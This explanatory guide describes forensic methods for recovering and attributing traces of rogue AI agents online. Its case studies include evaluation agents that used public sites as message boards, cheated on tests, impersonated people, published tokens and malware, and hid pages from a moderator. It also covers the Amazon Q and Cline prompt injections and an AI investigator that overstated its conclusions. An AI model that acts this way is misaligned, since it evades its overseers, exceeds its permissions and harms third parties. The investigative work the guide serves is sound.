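Deleting a repository removes its code, issues, pull requests and comments. Public forks (copies under other people's accounts) and downloaded copies survive. They contain the commits but generally not the discussions. A downloaded copy of the repository that AISI's agents used as a message board would include instructions saved as files, but not any that the agents had written as issue comments.

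### What an email proves

An email's header is the block of technical lines above the text. Mail programs hide most of these lines. The invented example below resembles what a developer might receive when an agent uses a file-transfer service under a false name.

```
Received: from out.transfer.example (198.51.100.9)
    by mx.inbox.example; Sun, 26 Jul 2026 14:03:10 +0000
Received: from web-4.transfer.example
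    by out.transfer.example; Sun, 26 Jul 2026 14:03:08 +0000
DKIM-Signature: d=transfer.example; s=key1;
    h=from:to:subject:date:message-id; ...
Message-ID: <a81f77@transfer.example>
From: "Anna Berg" <noreply@transfer.example>
```

Each mail server that handles a message adds a Received line at the top, so an investigator reads these lines from the bottom up. The recipient's provider wrote the top line, which makes it good evidence of which machine delivered the message and when. The lower lines are weaker evidence because a sender can insert false ones before the message leaves. They also often show only the sending service's machines. In this case, the header does not include the IP address from which the agent reached the transfer service's website.

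The Message-ID is a label the sending software gives a message. The sender can choose it, so it proves little by itself, but it is useful for matching records. If the same Message-ID appears in the developer's mailbox, the transfer service's log and the operator's transcript, all three probably concern the same email.

DKIM is a digital signature that the sending domain's mail server makes over an email's body and chosen header lines, using a private key. The domain publishes the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. A valid signature proves that a server holding the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts, but it does not prove who asked the server to send it. In the example, the signature shows that transfer.example sent an email bearing the name of "Anna Berg", who may not exist.

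GitHub also signs its notification emails this way, so an investigator can verify the maintainer's copy of the original description even if GitHub later removes the page. A screenshot of the description is much easier to fake.

These checks only work on the original message. Forwarding an email in the usual way creates a new message with a new header and without the original signature, so the recipient should instead save the complete original message as a file. The investigator should also save the domain's public key, because domain owners sometimes replace their keys and remove old ones from the DNS.

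An email can stay in a mailbox for years, but providers keep delivery logs for much less time. Microsoft's business email service, for example, lets an administrator trace messages from the past 90 days. A trace doesn't include the message's text, but it shows whether and when the service delivered the message, which is useful if the recipient has deleted it.

Temporary inboxes are more of a problem because they require no registration and delete incoming mail after minutes or hours. A reader comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists a "no-account email setup" among the events in the technical report. An agent can use such an address to receive the code that confirms a new GitHub account. Once the service deletes that email, the only readable copy may be in the operator's transcript, in the record of the tool call the agent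 used to open it. Some temporary inboxes also have no password, so someone other than the agent could have read the message.

### The short life of website logs

A web server normally writes one line to its access log for each request. A line might look like this:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [26/Jul/2026:14:02:11 +0000]
"GET /admin/login HTTP/1.1" 404 153 "-" "python-requests/2.32"
```

A machine at 203.0.113.7 asked for the page /admin/login, and the server answered with code 404, meaning the page does not exist. The last item is the user agent, which is the visiting program's description of itself. Here it names a common scripting tool, but an agent can set this text to imitate an ordinary browser. The log usually omits anything the visitor typed into a form, so if an agent posted a message or tried a password, the log may show only that it sent something to that page.

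Many sites use a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which receives visitors' requests and passes them to the site's server. Unless the owner has set up the server to record the visitor's IP address, every line of its log may show one of the network's addresses instead.

On the Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu, the default settings for the web server nginx start a new log each day and keep 14 old ones. The owner of a small site may never have looked at these settings, in which case the evidence is deleted after about two weeks.

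Public archives are unlikely to hold a replacement for a website's log, because they copy pages and a failed break-in doesn't change any. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The operator's transcripts may record the requests that agents make in such a probe, but the site owner may not know who the operator is. Transcripts can also miss requests made by background scripts, and the site's log is then the only record of those requests.

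Late discovery makes this worse. After the July incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. If such an audit finds an attack on a small website six months earlier, the site's log will almost certainly be gone, along with most of the GitHub records in the table above. Investigators would then have to rely on the operator's version of events.

The wording of transcripts can also mislead such an audit. In long runs, the model's software periodically replaces older material with a summary so that the agent can continue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that these summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. A search for statements about contacting real people could miss these cases. Searching for outside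 web addresses, account registrations and sent emails would be safer.

AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. These changes make early discovery of an incident more likely, and an alert on the same day leaves time to ask every platform for its records.

### Cleaning up and preserving evidence

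Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. They had good reason to act quickly, because hidden instructions could have reached someone's coding assistant, and other agents had already found and used the published token. But the posts, commits and accounts were also evidence of what the agents had done.

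The conflict is smaller than it looks, because stopping the harm rarely requires immediate deletion. GitHub can cancel a token, lock a discussion or hide a repository while keeping the data. The safest order is to make the material harmless, copy it, and only then delete it. Copying should start with whatever will vanish soonest:

1. The agent's machine and any temporary inboxes. Isolating a machine, as AISI did, stops the agent without erasing the disk, but shutting it down loses whatever was only in memory.
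2. The security logs of the agent's own accounts, which the operator may be unable to reach once the platform suspends them.
3. The public pages, with their edit histories and every commit that a force push replaced. This copy should include the raw text. The instructions in the GitHub issue were inside an HTML comment, which coding assistants could read but which did not appear on the page, so a screenshot would have missed them.
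4. The access logs of any small websites that appear in the transcripts, and the Git events in an organisation's audit log, which may have only days left.
5. The original emails in recipients' mailboxes.

The operator should record the hash of each copy when making it. It also needs to tell the people it notifies what to keep, since someone who learns that an email contains malware may sensibly delete it at once. Demir's container, for example, could have held evidence of the commands the agent ran there, but a careful person would normally destroy such a container after the test.

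Removing the public material prevents outsiders from comparing AISI's account with the original pages, even when the operator has copied everything. They must instead rely on whoever holds copies. AISI has partly addressed this. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts, a larger group could see redacted ones, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. To check the transcripts against the platform's records, METR would also need GitHub's preserved copies and access logs.

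AISI could also publish the hashes of the removed commits. Anyone who had saved a copy could then show that it was the same code, without the malware being put back online.

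## Recovering deleted records from public archives

Copies that other people have already made of a GitHub post remain after the post is deleted. For public activity, the most useful copy is usually in GH Archive.

### Searching GH Archive

When someone opens an issue, posts a comment or pushes code to a public repository, GitHub adds an event to its public feed. GH Archive saves the feed in hourly files. The file named 2015-01-01-15, for example, covers the hour from 15:00 UTC on 1 January 2015. BigQuery, Google's online database service, has the same data in daily, monthly and yearly tables. Anyone with a Google account can search it, and the first terabyte processed each month is free. A full search processes about 3 gigabytes for one day of data and 400 for a year, according to RAPTOR, an open-source security tool that uses AI agents as investigators.

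This search finds every issue event in one repository on one day:

```
SELECT created_at, actor.login, payload
FROM `githubarchive.day.20260128`
WHERE repo.name = 'cline/cline'
  AND type = 'IssuesEvent'
```

Each result gives the time, the account and a payload. The type of event determines what the payload contains and how much survives a deletion.

| Deleted from GitHub | What GH Archive can still hold | What it lacks |
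|---|---|---|
| Issue | Title and text when someone opened, closed or labelled it | Versions between those moments |
| Comment | Text as first posted | Later edits |
| Branch or tag | Its name, when it appeared and disappeared, and which account was responsible | The commit it pointed to |
| Pushed commits | Hashes of the latest commit before and after the push | The code |
| Gist or automated workflow run | Nothing, because the feed has no event for it | Everything |

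The comment row matters most for AISI's case. The Mythos 5 agent edited its posts after Demir's warning, but GH Archive should have the original comments, even if the agent deleted the old versions from GitHub's edit history. The push events would be under the agent's own fork, so a search limited to the myNetwork repository would miss them. The archive has nothing from private repositories, and it would not have the gist in which an agent published an access token.

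On 7 October 2025, GitHub (2025) removed commit summaries and counts from the feed's push events, and removed fields from pull request events that were slow to generate. GitHub described this as "no loss of data" because programs can fetch the missing details from its main interface, but they can do so only while the original exists. Neodyme explains that a push event used to list each commit in the push. If an agent pushed three commits today and then deleted the branch, the event would give only the hashes of the last commit and the commit before the push. GitHub did not list the fields that pull request events lost, so an investigator should check a recent file before relying on the feed for a deleted description.

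The change also broke a popular way of finding force pushes. For *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched for push events with zero commits, which often mean that someone moved a branch back to hide a mistake. He earned $25,000 in bug bounties from secrets in the hidden commits. RAPTOR's documentation recommends the same search, but newer events have no commit count, so the search returns nothing even when there were force pushes. Investigators can still find them by using the two hashes in each push event to check whether the new commit descends from the old one. If it doesn't, someone rewrote the branch.

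GH Archive also misses some events. lukaszgryglicki (2023), a user of its data, reported that the files lacked a pull request, an issue and five comments by a single GitHub user. The files did include lukaszgryglicki's own pull request. Gaps can therefore affect one account and not others, and an investigator could mistake such a gap for someone erasing that account's history.

### Commit dates and surviving commits

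A commit stores its dates as ordinary text, which an agent can forge. *Forging signed commits on GitHub* shows a commit whose author line ends in 1682188800, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 18:40 UTC on 22 April 2023. McCarthy and Cohen, in *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, list backdated commits among the signs of a malicious account.

The time of a push event is harder to falsify than the date on a commit because GitHub's server supplies it. If a commit is dated March but first appears in a push from July, the push shows only that the commit existed by July. The programmer may have kept the commit on a laptop for four months, or may have invented the March date.

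Investigators can also use a commit's hash from GH Archive to open commits from deleted forks and repositories. Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, explains that GitHub stores a repository and its forks together as one network. If an agent forks a project, adds a commit to the fork and then deletes the fork, anyone with the commit's hash can still open it through the original project's address. If the owner deletes the original instead, people can still open its commits through a surviving public fork, even commits that nobody copied into that fork. Leon easily found 40 working API keys (passwords for programs) in deleted forks of three popular repositories from one large AI company.

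GitHub also accepts a shortened hash, sometimes with only four characters. Four characters have 65,536 possible combinations, so an investigator without the hash can try them all.

In February 2026, the account hackerbot-claw used an AI agent to attack several projects, including the security scanner Trivy. About five hours earlier, another account, MegaGame10418, had opened a malicious pull request to Trivy. That account and its pull request later disappeared, and Trivy's repository became private. GitHub then treated another copy, fossabot/trivy, as the head of the public network of copies. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) recovered the malicious commit through that copy.

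This access can end, although Leon calls it permanent. GitHub can purge commits on request, and if a deleted repository had no forks, its code is usually gone. Shared storage can also mislead investigators, because a commit that opens under a project's address may come from a stranger's fork. GitHub shows a banner warning of this, but a screenshot can easily leave it out.

### Web pages, source code and packages

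Other archives hold material that GH Archive does not.

| Archive | How it captures | What it misses | Effect of a removal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Crawlers and visitors save individual pages, with the time of capture | Pages behind a login; changes between captures | The Internet Archive, which runs it, may hide every capture of a page or site |
| Software Heritage | Crawlers copy files, commits and branches from code-hosting sites and package registries | Issues and comments; commits that come and go between visits | It may withdraw content, for example after a legal complaint |
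| Mirrors of package registries | They copy all packages, or only those that their users request | Versions that disappear before the mirror copies them | Some mirrors copy deletions too, while others keep the package |
| Search indexes | Crawlers read pages so that people can search them | Usually everything but a title and a short extract | The result disappears, but copies elsewhere remain |

The Wayback Machine is the best of these archives for recovering a deleted GitHub discussion. According to RAPTOR's documentation, it often has the text of issues and pull request conversations, but often lacks the tab that shows the changed files. Software Heritage is better for the files. It identifies commits by the same hashes as Git, so an investigator can look up a commit hash from GH Archive there.

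A package mirror may have the only copy of what users installed. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, for instance, any mirror that updated before the package's removal could have saved it. Companies often run private mirrors, so it can be worth asking a company whose staff installed the package whether it still has a copy.

Search indexes are now mostly useful for finding leads. Google stopped offering cached copies of pages in 2024, and McCarthy and Cohen point out that GitHub's code search covers only a project's default branch. Wikis keep their own edit histories, which investigators can sometimes use to rebuild deleted pages. A court might not accept an archived page as evidence.

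### The tampering with Amazon's repository

In July 2025 an attacker put a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, through the public repository aws-toolkit-vscode. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, by security researcher Michael Bargury, reconstructs the attack from public records. The attacker may well have been a person working without an agent, but the same method would work for recovering an agent's actions.

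GH Archive still had records of two events that were missing from GitHub. The account lkmanka58 posted an abusive complaint about Amazon Q at 07:52 UTC on 13 July, and the project's own automation account created a tag named "stability" at 19:41.

Bargury then read the commits. One, dated 20:10, changed a backup file so that it would start Amazon Q with the malicious prompt and let it act without asking permission. Another, dated 20:30, made the project's packaging script download that file from the "stability" tag and build it into the product, but only for production releases, so tests would not reveal it. He also compared versions 1.83.0 and 1.84.0 and found the second commit in the version Amazon released on 17 July.

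AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirmed that the attacker had used an access token with excessive permissions, and that the malicious code went out in version 1.84.0 but failed to run because of a syntax error. AWS also published that version's SHA-256 hash, which investigators can use to check whether an old copy is authentic.

Some of the timeline is less certain. The 20:30 commit had the same message and author date as a harmless commit by another developer, which suggests that the attacker copied both. That time may be false if Bargury took it from the commit rather than from a push event. The tag appeared before the malicious version of the file, so either someone later moved the tag or one of the times is wrong. A push event for the tag would help settle which.

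Bargury also wondered why the archived record of the tag had no commit hash. This is probably not suspicious, because GitHub's documentation lists no hash among the fields of an event that creates a tag.

The biggest gap was how the attacker got the token. The attacker told a journalist that it began with a pull request in late June from "a random account". Bargury searched GH Archive for June activity by lkmanka58 in the repository and found none. RAPTOR's documentation includes a similar search as an example, in which an empty result would disprove the claim. But Bargury's search covered only one username, and the attacker had not named the account. AWS (2025) later reported that the attacker had extracted the token with a technique that works through a pull request. Bargury told The Stack that the malicious pull requests were the key missing evidence (*Five questions for AWS after a troubling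 supply chain breach*). A better search would cover every pull request opened in the repository that June, from any account.

Speed also mattered. GH Archive listed three pushes to another of lkmanka58's repositories, but the code disappeared with the account, a day after Bargury had read it.

### An AI investigator names the wrong person

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used Claude to sort new issues on its GitHub page. On 28 January 2026 an account called glthub-actions, spelled with a lowercase L to look like "github", opened issue 8904 with a title that told Claude to install a malicious package. On 17 February someone used stolen credentials to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours. Bargury investigated with RAPTOR, a tool he helped create that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, and published the session as *Claude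 Code transcript* (2026).

GH Archive had the issue's original title from 03:51 UTC and its replacement, "user error", from about five minutes later. The original title contained the hash of a commit from the attacker's fork, and GitHub still had that commit. RAPTOR later found three more commits. All four contained code to download a script from gists that no longer existed, and RAPTOR could not recover the script from GH Archive or the Wayback Machine.

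RAPTOR did much worse at interpreting the evidence. It concluded from 2,962 pieces of evidence that Adnan Khan, the researcher who had reported the flaw to Cline, had carried out the attack as a demonstration. The conclusion came from a file labelled as a confirmed hypothesis. Bargury wrote in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* that the tool had "nailed it".

Bargury's follow-up questions exposed several errors. He asked for a blog post that the report dated to 1 January, and RAPTOR replied that there was none. Khan had published on 9 February, and 1 January was the date he gave for his first private report. Bargury also asked for the evidence that Cline had ignored Khan's warnings, and the only source was Khan's own blog.

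Khan then explained that two other accounts in the case were his but that glthub-actions was not. His test repository had been public, with working examples of the attack from 2 January. Anyone could have copied the technique before his blog post appeared, which removed much of the case against him. RAPTOR changed its finding to high confidence that Khan did not run the account, citing his denial. But a guilty person would also deny it, so the denial alone can't support that rating. The public repository is better evidence because it gives an innocent explanation for the match.

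Bargury also questioned a web address that RAPTOR had listed as the attacker's. Security testers use such callback addresses to detect whether their code has run on someone else's machine. RAPTOR checked its saved evidence and found two:

| Callback address begins | Where it appeared | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| ar5tlcjr | A commit by gcbrun, one of Khan's accounts | Khan's |
| 637rio6p | A comment in a repository owned by glthub-actions | Probably the attacker's |

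The report had listed Khan's address, so Bargury was right to object. RAPTOR then said that the second one was "genuinely" the attacker's, although *Claude Code transcript* shows that the saved record listed the comment's author as "unknown". RAPTOR based its claim on who owned the repository, but other people can comment in a public repository. Events in GH Archive normally include the account, so another search might have quickly identified the comment's author.

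The final version, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), still contains mistakes. It says the second address appeared in the attacker's commits to private forks, but the saved record is a comment from a public archive. It also expresses high confidence that glthub-actions published the altered version of Cline, while RAPTOR's corrected table lists confidence as low because no direct evidence linked the account to the publication. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* more cautiously attributes the attack to an unknown actor.

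The report also attributes an attack on a New Relic test repository on 27 January to glthub-actions. BoostSecurity reviewed the events there and names three accounts, none of them glthub-actions. BoostSecurity attributes a similar attempt at 19:53 that day to MegaGame10418. glthub-actions and MegaGame10418 may be two accounts, or one that changed its name. GitHub gives each account a permanent number, so comparing the numbers in the archived events would show whether they are the same account.

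### When a missing record is evidence

McCarthy and Cohen list deleted users, deleted forks and missing workflow runs as possible signs of an attack. They also warn that third-party archives have gaps, and that both attackers and defenders delete evidence. To show that someone deleted a record, an investigator first needs evidence that it existed.

An old event in GH Archive is enough to prove that an account once existed. If the profile page now gives a "not found" error, the owner may have deleted or renamed the account, or GitHub may have suspended it. Searching for the account's numeric ID would reveal a new name. Deletion and suspension produce the same error, so usually only GitHub can confirm which happened.

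When a fork is missing from GitHub, an archived event can show when someone created it. GitHub gives the same error for deleted and private repositories, so the error doesn't show whether the fork was deleted or made private. If GH Archive has no record of the fork either, the fork may never have existed, or the archive may have missed it.

Gaps in issue numbers can point to missing records without the help of an archive. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so if 8903 and 8905 exist but 8904 doesn't, something probably had that number, though it might have been a discussion or an issue that someone moved to another project. Users normally can't delete pull requests, so a missing one suggests that GitHub's staff intervened, as BoostSecurity inferred about MegaGame10418's missing pull request.

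Workflow runs are the most error-prone case. RAPTOR's documentation describes a test for whether an automated workflow made a commit or an attacker used a stolen token directly. The test searches GH Archive for a workflow event within ten minutes of the commit and treats the lack of one as proof of direct access. The documentation cites the Amazon case as a success because there were 18 workflow events that day, none near the malicious commit. But GitHub's current list of public events has no workflow event, so with today's feed the test would indicate direct access for every commit. AWS's confirmation that the attacker used a stolen token doesn't make the test valid.

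The project's own list of runs is a better place to look. GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order, so if runs 411 and 413 are listed but 412 is missing, someone probably deleted 412. If the logs are missing for every run before a certain date, they more likely expired at the end of the retention period.

The Wayback Machine shows different messages for a page it has never saved and for one it has excluded. An exclusion suggests that someone asked for removal, though the request may have covered the whole site and been made for unrelated reasons.

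### Are these archives "immutable"?

An agent that controls a GitHub account can't use it to change events that GH Archive has already saved. But the people who run the archive can alter or remove files, so RAPTOR's documentation overstates its reliability by calling it "immutable" and "your ground truth". GH Archive does not describe any signatures or published hashes that would expose such changes. The main protection is that others have downloaded the same files, so an investigator in a serious dispute should compare copies from several holders.

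The archive also can't correct mistakes in GitHub's feed. RAPTOR verifies an archived event by searching for it again in GH Archive, which confirms only that RAPTOR copied it correctly. A notification email in a maintainer's mailbox is a better check on the event's text because GitHub sent it separately.

Even an accurate event may mislead. In the Amazon case, the archive shows that the project's automation account created the "stability" tag, but not who controlled the account. *GitHub Archive* (2026), the instructions that RAPTOR's agents follow when they search the archive, says that only the times and structure are tamper-proof, while the text inside events comes from the people under investigation.

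Those instructions also tell the agents never to obey commands they find in that text. An AI investigator that retrieves the title of issue 8904, for example, reads the same instruction that hijacked Claude and could be hijacked too.

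## Linking activity to an agent and its operator

In the Cline case, RAPTOR recovered most of the posts and commits correctly and still blamed the wrong person for them. Attribution is less likely to go wrong when an investigator splits it into three inferences and looks for evidence of each:

- An AI agent wrote the posts, not a person or a simple script.
- The posts came from one group of agents that shared tasks or exchanged messages.
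- A particular company ran those agents.

The available evidence can establish one of these without establishing another. The operator is usually the hardest to establish, partly because it may not be the company that made the model. Anyone can pay OpenAI for access to a model and run an agent with it.

In September 2026, four researchers used public records to draw all three inferences about thousands of posts on a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed a day later that its agents had written there. The case is useful for judging the clues because outsiders can rarely compare an attribution with the operator's own answer.

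### The posts on DSEWiki

After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers looked for traces of other agents on the public internet. They tried several methods, and the one that worked began by identifying likely website software, before they had seen any suspicious posts. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes their account. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to even if its operator had meant it only to read. Kimi's answers included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name UseModWiki, a wiki program more than 20 years old.

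In late August, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues found agent activity on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then about 17,000 in a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). The agents had been working on timed tasks that required them to look up facts on the web over several rounds. They used the wiki to share answers, and some tried to predict which questions would come next.

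| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on UseModWiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts removing them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 21 June | First visits from OpenAI's own network |
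| 22 June | Editing stops |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits on a different topic |

The moderator had deleted many of the pages by the time the researchers arrived, so the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. This method can recover only edits that an agent saved and the wiki still holds. If a wiki has also purged a deleted page's history, an outsider needs an archived copy or the operator's transcripts. The researchers had no transcripts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done. An agent's post saying it tried something is weaker evidence than a record of the attempt.

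News reports gave different totals for the posts, but most are compatible. In the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported "more than 15,000" edits on DSEWiki, which is consistent with SiliconANGLE's figure of roughly 17,000. The total of about 18,000 also includes posts on other sites, such as PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. Ars Technica placed all 18,000 on DSEWiki, which seems to be a mistake.

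### Evidence that the writers were agents, and one group

The researchers recognised the posts as the work of AI agents partly by how quickly they appeared. In the busiest week, the wiki averaged an edit about every 47 seconds, day and night. That rate rules out one person typing, but not an ordinary spam script, which can post even faster.

The agents' reaction to the moderator is better evidence. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. A simple script would not do this unless its author had foreseen the problem. A person supervising a script might, so the content of the posts matters too. The writers called themselves and one another agents and were working through the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models.

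Calling oneself an agent proves little on its own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, where people can also post through agents' accounts. It cites an estimate that a majority of the active accounts may involve human influence. People on Moltbook have an audience, which gives them a reason to pose as agents. But hardly anyone had used DSEWiki for ten years, so a hoaxer there would have had almost no audience.

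There is also good evidence that most of the posts came from one group. The agents answered one another's questions and passed answers from one batch of agents to the next. About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, whereas unrelated agents would probably have used a wider mix of clouds. The other 1.5% is about 250 edits, and Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents also used Tor and addresses at two other cloud companies, so a search limited to Azure would have missed some of the activity.

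The posts appear under more than 3,700 names, but the number of agents is unknown because an agent can change its name between posts and two agents can pick the same one. A smaller number of agents could therefore look like thousands. The opposite happened at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents looked like a single intruder.

Investigators can also mistake separate groups of agents for one. The wiki activity overlapped in time with the message board on OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the agents on both were trying to cheat on tests, but Von Arx and colleagues concluded that they were probably separate groups. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, while those that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed environment. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated. The burst on 1 and 2 July may come from another group, since its topic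 was different. OpenAI could settle this by checking which test run each transcript belongs to.

### How much an Azure address proves

OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a vast number of other companies. A likelihood ratio expresses how much a clue like this is worth:

```
                    probability of the trace if the hypothesis is true
likelihood ratio = ----------------------------------------------------
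                    probability of the trace if the hypothesis is false
```

A ratio of 1 means the trace doesn't help decide the question, because it is equally likely either way. A ratio of 100 means the trace is strong evidence. To use the ratio, an investigator multiplies it by the odds they gave the hypothesis before considering the trace.

Suppose an investigator finds a suspicious post that an AI agent clearly wrote, and wants to know whether OpenAI ran the agent. All the numbers here are invented. Before looking at the address the post came from, she thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI did, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds that the address belongs to Azure. She estimates that 95% of posts by OpenAI's agents would come from Azure, against 25% of posts by other operators' agents, so the likelihood ratio is 95 / 25 = 3.8. The odds become 3.8 to 9, a probability of about 30%, which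 is three times her first estimate but still means that OpenAI is probably not the operator.

She then finds four more Azure posts by the same agents. For identifying the operator, the five addresses together are little more than one clue, because an operator often runs a whole test on one cloud. Once she knows that the first post came from Azure, she should expect the others to come from there whoever the operator is. Multiplying by 3.8 for each of the five posts, which gives a probability of about 99%, would therefore be a serious error. The roughly 16,700 Azure edits on DSEWiki also count as little more than one clue to the company, but they are much stronger evidence that the posts belong together.

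Different kinds of clue can also depend on each other. An investigator can account for this by estimating each probability given the earlier clues, as in this table, which continues the invented example.

| Trace | Probability if OpenAI ran the agent | Probability if another operator did | Likelihood ratio | Running estimate that it was OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure address | 95% | 25% | 3.8 | 30% |
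| A name like "OpenAIResearcher", given the Azure address | 50% | 10% | 5 | 68% |
| Text that mentions OpenAI, given the address and name | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 72% |

The last clue adds little because an agent that calls itself OpenAIResearcher will probably mention OpenAI in its posts, whoever runs it. If the investigator had considered that text alone, she might have given it a ratio of 10. Multiplying by 10 instead of 1.2 would have raised her estimate from 68% to about 95% by counting nearly the same fact twice.

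The name and the address are not independent clues either. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so another company might run an OpenAI model on an Azure machine. That company's agent might well pick a name that mentions OpenAI, and both clues would then be present even though OpenAI wasn't the operator. The 10% in the table allows for this.

Investigators seldom have good figures for such a table in real cases. Filling it in is still worthwhile because it makes them consider how often the same trace would appear if they were wrong.

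### Names, visits and the end of the editing

About half of the names on DSEWiki suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". But the agents could type any name they liked, and Von Arx and colleagues found that some impersonated the wiki's moderators. AISI's agent likewise posed as invented people. A name is an unverified claim unless a cryptographic key backs it. The OpenAI names are still some evidence, because agents with no link to OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it thousands of times, but they may point to the model's maker rather than the agent's operator.

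The visits to the site are stronger evidence. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from IP addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began on 21 June, and that the visitor browsed the way a person would. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits "by OpenAI employees after the episode". An IP address identifies only a network, so the browsing pattern matters in attributing the visits to employees.

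OpenAI also operates crawlers, programs that read web pages automatically, so an access log entry containing "OpenAI" may only record a crawler's visit. OpenAI's documentation gives the user agent for its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and refers to published IP ranges. Anyone can copy the user agent, so checking the IP address is more reliable. A visit is hard to explain as routine crawling if it comes from an office IP address outside the crawler ranges and the visitor pauses and wanders between pages like a human reader.

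The editing stopped the next day. A stop alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was running the agents, because agents also stop when their test ends or a site blocks them. The evidence is stronger because the stop came after OpenAI's staff visited. If another company had been running the agents, the staff might still have visited out of curiosity, but they could not have switched the agents off. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes the report's description of the drop as "likely due to OpenAI intervention". "Likely" seems right, because one visit followed by one stop could be a coincidence. There were also edits in July, so whatever happened on 22 June did not keep every agent away permanently.

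The public clues made OpenAI by far the most probable operator. Ars Technica describes the researchers' identification of OpenAI as partly an educated guess, which was fair at the time of publication. Reuters had information that the researchers' report lacked, from two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.

OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, since Reuters and the authors had declined to share it. On 5 September it published a statement about the wiki incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites" (reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). This is much better evidence than any of the outside clues, because OpenAI has the transcripts and a company has little to gain from falsely admitting to something like this. *OpenAI’s AI agents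 secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission also confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki.

In its admission, OpenAI did not name the other sites, confirm the number of edits or, as Nolan points out, explain when it had learned of the activity. The statement also does not show whether some of the 17,000 edits came from another company's agents that had found the board and joined in. That possibility is more plausible than it may sound, since an Anthropic model's entry in the NanoGPT contest cited a pull request that an OpenAI model had opened.

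### The volunteers' searches for other sites

Within hours of the report's publication, other people were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the group's finds contain only a handful of posts.

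Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe several ways of linking a new site to the German wiki, some much stronger than others.

The best link is an identical string of data on two sites at around the same time. If the string is long and seemingly random, an unrelated writer would almost never produce it by chance. A matching username is weaker evidence, especially if it is a common word. Many of the investigators also looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa, but those could come from another company's agents working on a similar test or from a person with the same question. In some cases the addresses pointed to Azure, which adds little for the reasons above.

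A wide search also produces chance matches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a username appears by coincidence on one wiki in 10,000. A match is a decent clue if someone checked only one wiki, but someone whose AI agent checks 50,000 should expect about five matches by coincidence alone.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up. Agents edited it nearly 30 times from May to July and posted links for other agents to use in their tasks. Investigators also found more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer task on simple text-sharing sites. The public statistics page of a link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of visits to a single address. It also exposed the agents' requests for FBI crime statistics and one user's access key. The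 software developer Kenneth DeGraff linked this activity to the group. The requests are a useful clue because they show what the agents were working on. The key is less useful because agents had collected such keys from public pages where anyone could have found them.

The investigators disagree about how many sites the agents used.

| Who counted | Number of sites | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
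| DeGraff | At least 10 | Sites where he found information that agents had left |
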